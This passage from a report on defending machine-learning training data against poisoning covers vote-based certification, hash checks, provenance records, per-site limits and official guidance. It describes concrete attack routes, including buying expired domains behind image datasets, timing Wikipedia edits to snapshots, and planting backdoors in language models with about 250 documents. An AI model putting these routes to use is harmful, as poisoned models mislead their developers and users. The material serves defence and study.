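Unlike the methods described so far, *partition-based certification* provides a guarantee against future attacks, as long as the attacker can alter only a limited number of examples. The developer splits the training data into *k* parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every input. Each altered example can therefore affect only one model's vote.

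Suppose 200 models classify a sign, with 140 voting for "stop" and 60 for "speed limit". Each altered example can move at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", reducing the lead of 80 by two. After 40 altered examples, the vote could be tied at 100 each. The answer is therefore guaranteed to stay the same with up to 40 altered examples if ties go to "stop", or 39 if they go to "speed limit".

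The guarantee holds only if the developer assigns examples to parts using something the attacker can't change. If the developer assigns files by their content, altering a file can move it from one part to another. It can then affect two models, which halves the guarantee to 20, or 19. Training must also be repeatable, so that a model whose part is unaltered always votes the same way.

Splitting the data among models lowers accuracy because each model sees only a fraction of it. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 82.6%, compared with 94.69% on the full dataset. Voting may recover some of this loss. Even if ten models all agree, the guarantee covers at most five altered images. Covering 40 takes at least 80 models, each trained on no more than 625 images, and more models are needed if the vote is split.

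Realistic attacks can easily exceed these limits. Several backdoor experiments described earlier altered 500 or 600 images. Guaranteeing protection against 500 altered images would take at least 1,000 models, which for CIFAR-10 would leave each model 50 training images. Protecting against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would take at least 500 language models. Splitting even the largest corpus in that study among them would give each model about 520 million tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest corpus.

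The guarantee is a lower limit, so a real attack may need many more poisoned examples than it covers. It is more useful if the developer puts all files from one source in the same part, because it then covers a number of compromised sources rather than a number of files. It offers no protection against availability poisoning of the whole dataset, because every model then trains on poisoned examples.

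### Which method for which poison

For availability poisons, the results in this table are accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images unless it says otherwise.

| Poison | Method to try first | Best evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise of unknown form | Adversarial training | 84–87% across eight kinds of noise | 7 to 11 points on clean CIFAR-10; larger perturbations can survive |
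| One planted pixel per class | Orthogonal projection, or RandAugment with Cutout | 87.94% and 79.70% | Projection is costly with many classes; extra pixels weaken augmentation |
| One faint pattern shared by each class | Orthogonal projection | 88–90% | 47 points on clean CIFAR-100 |
| Planted pixel plus faint noise | Adversarial training with RandAugment | 46.23% | No tested method restores useful accuracy |
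| Unknown availability poison, larger images | VESPR | At least 45.20% on 100 ImageNet classes | Well below accuracy on clean data |
| Patch trigger, vision transformer | Covering the most influential region | Attack success falls from 61.40% to 16.40% | Ineffective for convolutional networks |
| Trigger spread over the image, vision transformer | Shuffling squares | Catches 67–91% of triggered images | Wrongly flags 4–19% of clean images |
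| A few dozen altered examples of any kind | Partition and vote | Guarantee for each prediction | Large loss of accuracy |
| Language-model backdoor with known behaviour | Fine-tuning on contradicting examples | Attack success falls below 30% | The developer must know the behaviour |

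## Sourcing and maintaining data

No training method stops every poison, so dataset builders also have to control who can add examples, which is difficult on the open web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned web images.

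### Pictures that change after publication

Publishers of captioned image collections rarely distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. They publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve different images to people who download the collection later. The buyer can't change the captions, which are part of the published list.

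For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images, far more than some attacks need. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model that matches images with text. The model then misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

Newly released datasets are exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought the expired domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Collecting the images had taken nearly a year, long enough for those domains to expire.

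To find out whether people still download older lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of real attacks by searching for sites whose owner and images had both changed. In CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million images, the only match by image similarity was a site that returned advertisements. They found no attack in LAION-400M either, though they inspected only a few thousand of its 5.6 million sites.

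### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train models on snapshots of the encyclopedia. A snapshot keeps any bad edit still in place when the software copied the page. As of 2022, the software started each snapshot of the English edition on a fixed date and copied articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict when it would copy an article and edit that article shortly before.

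Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. The researchers worked only from public edit records and changed no articles. They expect that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so 6.5% is about 400,000. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, an attacker could place about 400 poisoned documents, more than the 250 that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models.

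### What maintainers changed

The researchers told the maintainers before publishing. Six of the collections, including LAION-400M and CC3M, then added SHA-256 hashes of their images. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel of an image changes its hash. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download tool, an option to check hashes.

Adoption of these defenses has been uneven. Three datasets released after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no hashes. Two old face datasets had them from early on, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem with snapshots, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to how it makes them.

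Protecting Wikipedia alone would leave most text exposed, because it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). The study found that attackers can get text into such corpora through public comment sections but are unlikely to succeed with automatically placed advertisements.

### Confirmed, suspected and attempted attacks

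NIST lists three confirmed cases of poisoning outside research, all fairly old. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. In the third case, someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware database, so that it misclassified that family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from new submissions after release, so attackers could poison them directly by submitting data.

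Many recent reports of poisoning concern false pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web while it answers. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his website and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Developers don't normally retrain a large model that fast, so the chatbots probably found the page by searching. Arab48's *دراسة تحذّر من سهولة التلاعب بمخرجات الذكاء الاصطناعي عبر محتوى المستخدمين* (2026) reports that Cornell University researchers similarly swayed some answers with a 13-word post. Blocking a page stops a chatbot from retrieving it, but doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it during training.

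The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is a suspected case of data poisoning. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites research that describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make models repeat propaganda. It also cites a later finding that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. Chatbots can find pages through live search, so these citations don't establish that any model was trained on them.

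Some people poison data openly. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (January 2026) describes Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to link to pages of false information for AI crawlers to collect. Alden's *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (2026) describes iocaine, a program that generates nonsense for the same purpose. Developers who crawl the web should expect to collect such pages, but the pages' existence doesn't show that they have damaged a model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that large AI companies filter their data, and that hospitals and banks may be easier targets because their models often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks.

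### Hashes and records of origin

At 32 bytes each, hashes for five billion images take up only 160 gigabytes, while the images themselves take up several hundred terabytes. The main drawback of checking hashes is the amount of data a developer has to discard. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 originals. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing, but a strict check would reject them all.

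Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash, so perceptual hashes offer little protection. A developer who is allowed to keep a copy can avoid much of the loss by downloading the images once, hashing them, and training from that copy.

If a hash check rejects no images from a list several years old, it probably isn't running. Even a working check accepts any image that was poisoned before the publisher computed its hash.

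A provenance record should list each example's address, time of collection, hash, contributor, the person who assigned the label and every later change. For synthetic data, it should also name the model that generated it, because a model can pass on hidden traits through data that look harmless. If someone later discovers an attack, the developer can use the record to find and remove everything from the same source. NIST describes methods that trace a known attack back to the training examples responsible, and the record links those examples to a contributor.

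Keeping records of where training data came from takes staff time and may involve storing personal data. A developer can check these records for gaps by picking 100 training examples at random and trying to trace each one to its origin.

### Waiting before using a snapshot

Delaying the release of a Wikipedia snapshot gives moderators time to find bad edits. The site would have to copy its pages, wait, and then apply any corrections from trusted editors before releasing the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review period for English Wikipedia from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

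Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would also help. If moderators take an average of 2.5 hours to remove a bad edit, the edit is present for about a tenth of the period, so roughly nine in ten of the targeted articles would be copied without it. An attacker who keeps restoring the edits from new accounts would get more of them into the copy.

Developers can get some of this protection without Wikipedia's help. They can wait a week after a snapshot appears, then use the public edit history to drop any article whose copied version an editor has since reverted. The text will be slightly out of date, and the method works poorly for articles that few people watch. If developers later find many reverted edits still in the training copy, the delay was too short.

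### A limit on each source

If a developer limits each website to 0.001% of a corpus, the number of documents a site can supply grows with the corpus. The table compares this limit with a fixed limit of 50 documents per site and shows how many sites an attacker must control to insert 250 documents.

| Documents in the corpus | Allowed per site at 0.001% | Sites needed | Allowed per site, fixed limit | Sites needed |
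|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| 10 million | 100 | 3 | 50 | 5 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 1 | 50 | 5 |

Limiting how many documents each site can contribute to a corpus makes a backdoor attack more expensive but can't rule it out. The number of documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. If it needs 250, a limit of 0.001% of the corpus per site no longer stops a single-site attack once the corpus reaches 25 million documents. A fixed limit of 50 documents per site doesn't weaken as the corpus grows, but an attacker can get around it with five sites. In general, an attack that needs *P* documents under a limit of *c* per site requires *P*/*c* sites, rounded up. Assuming a domain costs $10 a year, the 250-document attack costs $50 with a limit of 50, $250 with a limit of 10, and $2,500 with a limit of 1.

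A per-site limit also removes good data. A limit of 50 would discard nearly all of Wikipedia or a large newspaper. The developer can exempt sites with reliable editors, but where the public writes the content, the limit should apply to each contributor rather than to the site.

A per-site limit doesn't stop someone from posting a single comment on each of 250 sites. Removing comments before training prevents this but loses much of the conversational text. Signs that someone is evading the limit include many small sites that share an owner or host, or that were registered around the same time.

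### Near-duplicates

An attacker with many sites can save effort by posting almost the same document on all of them. Software can find such copies by comparing short sequences of words, and the developer keeps one from each group. This also removes harmless repetition, such as quotations and standard legal text. The developer can test the filter by adding a few slightly reworded copies of a harmless document.

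The filter would probably miss poison like that of Souly and colleagues, because their poisoned documents share little except the trigger. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

Removing duplicates can also interfere with checking whether sources agree. NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly with Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends removing near-duplicates. It also suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. Developers have to count those websites before removing the copies, treating all sites under one owner as one. Requiring agreement also excludes correct information that only one site has published.

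### Stricter rules for small fine-tuning sets

A limit of 50 is far too high for fine-tuning. In Souly and colleagues' tests with 1,000 examples, as few as 20 poisoned examples were enough. With a limit of 10 per contributor, two people working together could reach 20, and the developer would need at least 100 contributors to collect all 1,000 examples. Companies often buy such examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, although Souly and colleagues note that nobody has closely studied how practical this is.

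Because the dataset is small, a second person can check every example. At two minutes each, 1,000 examples take about 33 hours. To measure how well the review works, the developer can plant some wrong examples, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the ones they miss before training. Reviewers will still miss poison that looks correct, so the developer also needs to know who wrote each example.

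### Scanner marks and other accidents

Developers can use the same records to find shortcuts that nobody planted, such as the hospital marks on X-rays described earlier. Before training, they can check for the risk of such shortcuts by testing how well an example's source alone predicts its label.

For example, two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays. Pneumonia appears in 800 of the first hospital's images and 100 of the second's. Someone who answers "healthy" for every image is right 1,100 times out of 2,000, or 55%. Someone who knows only which hospital each image came from can answer "pneumonia" for the first hospital and "healthy" for the second, and be right 1,700 times, or 85%.

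A network that learns only the scanner mark would also score about 85% on images held back at random. But it would give every patient at the same hospital the same answer, so it couldn't tell which of them were sick.

The developer should find each source's most common label in one part of the data, then measure how accurately it predicts the labels in another part. Otherwise, a source with only one example would seem to predict its label perfectly. The same check works for file format, image size, date, camera model and the compression settings that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

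One remedy is to balance the sources by keeping 200 images each of sick and healthy patients from the first hospital and 100 each from the second. Predicting illness from the hospital alone is then only 50% accurate, but just 600 of the 2,000 images remain. Giving more weight to the rarer combinations of hospital and diagnosis during training uses all 2,000 images, but the model then depends heavily on the first hospital's 200 healthy patients and the second's 100 sick ones.

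Covering the scanner mark costs less but may not be enough, because images from the two hospitals can differ in other ways. To check, the developer can train a network to identify the hospital from the covered images. If the network succeeds, the images still contain something that could serve as a shortcut.

This check can also expose a crude attack in which one source supplies only poisoned examples with a single label. It won't expose an attacker who adds clean examples with other labels. Harmless sources can score high too. A website about birds, for example, will naturally supply pictures of birds.

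### A test set from elsewhere

The test set should come from different sources and equipment than the training data, and different people should label it, so that it is less likely to share the training data's shortcuts. For the X-ray classifier, this means testing on images from hospitals that supplied no training images.

Such a set is expensive to collect but needn't be large. With 1,000 examples and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about one percentage point. If the model scores 97% on held-back data and 88% on the separate set, chance can't explain the gap. The cause may still be harmless, such as harder images in the separate set. Accuracy on the separate set won't reveal a backdoor.

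A separate evaluation set loses its value if developers use it repeatedly to choose between models, or if its images end up in the training data. Developers should compare the hashes of its images with those of the training images and replace some of its examples regularly.

### What official guidance asks for

The two main documents are advisory. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), published in March, is a taxonomy of attacks and defences. The joint guidance followed in May, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators to review it.

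The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that publishers provide hashes of their data and that users check them. They also recommend a signed record of every change to the data, delayed or randomised snapshots, regular audits, and a formal statement from suppliers that their data contain no known poison. Such a statement doesn't cover poison that nobody has found yet. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

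The documents leave most of the numbers to the developer. Neither limits the number of examples per source, defines what counts as one source or specifies how long to delay a snapshot. The agencies say it is currently impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data. To address misleading artefacts, they advise developers to audit the data and make it representative, but they don't name a test such as predicting labels from the source.

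Some of the advice could also give false confidence. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but a larger clean dataset gave little protection against backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The agencies also say that sudden changes in a model's performance suggest an attack and gradual ones suggest that the input data have shifted, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change.

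NIST likewise says that standard performance measures usually reveal availability poisoning, but it doesn't say that the test data must come from a separate source. It acknowledges that poison in a large corpus may be very hard to find, so it advises developers to treat the finished model as an untrusted component and design the surrounding application to limit the harm from bad outputs.
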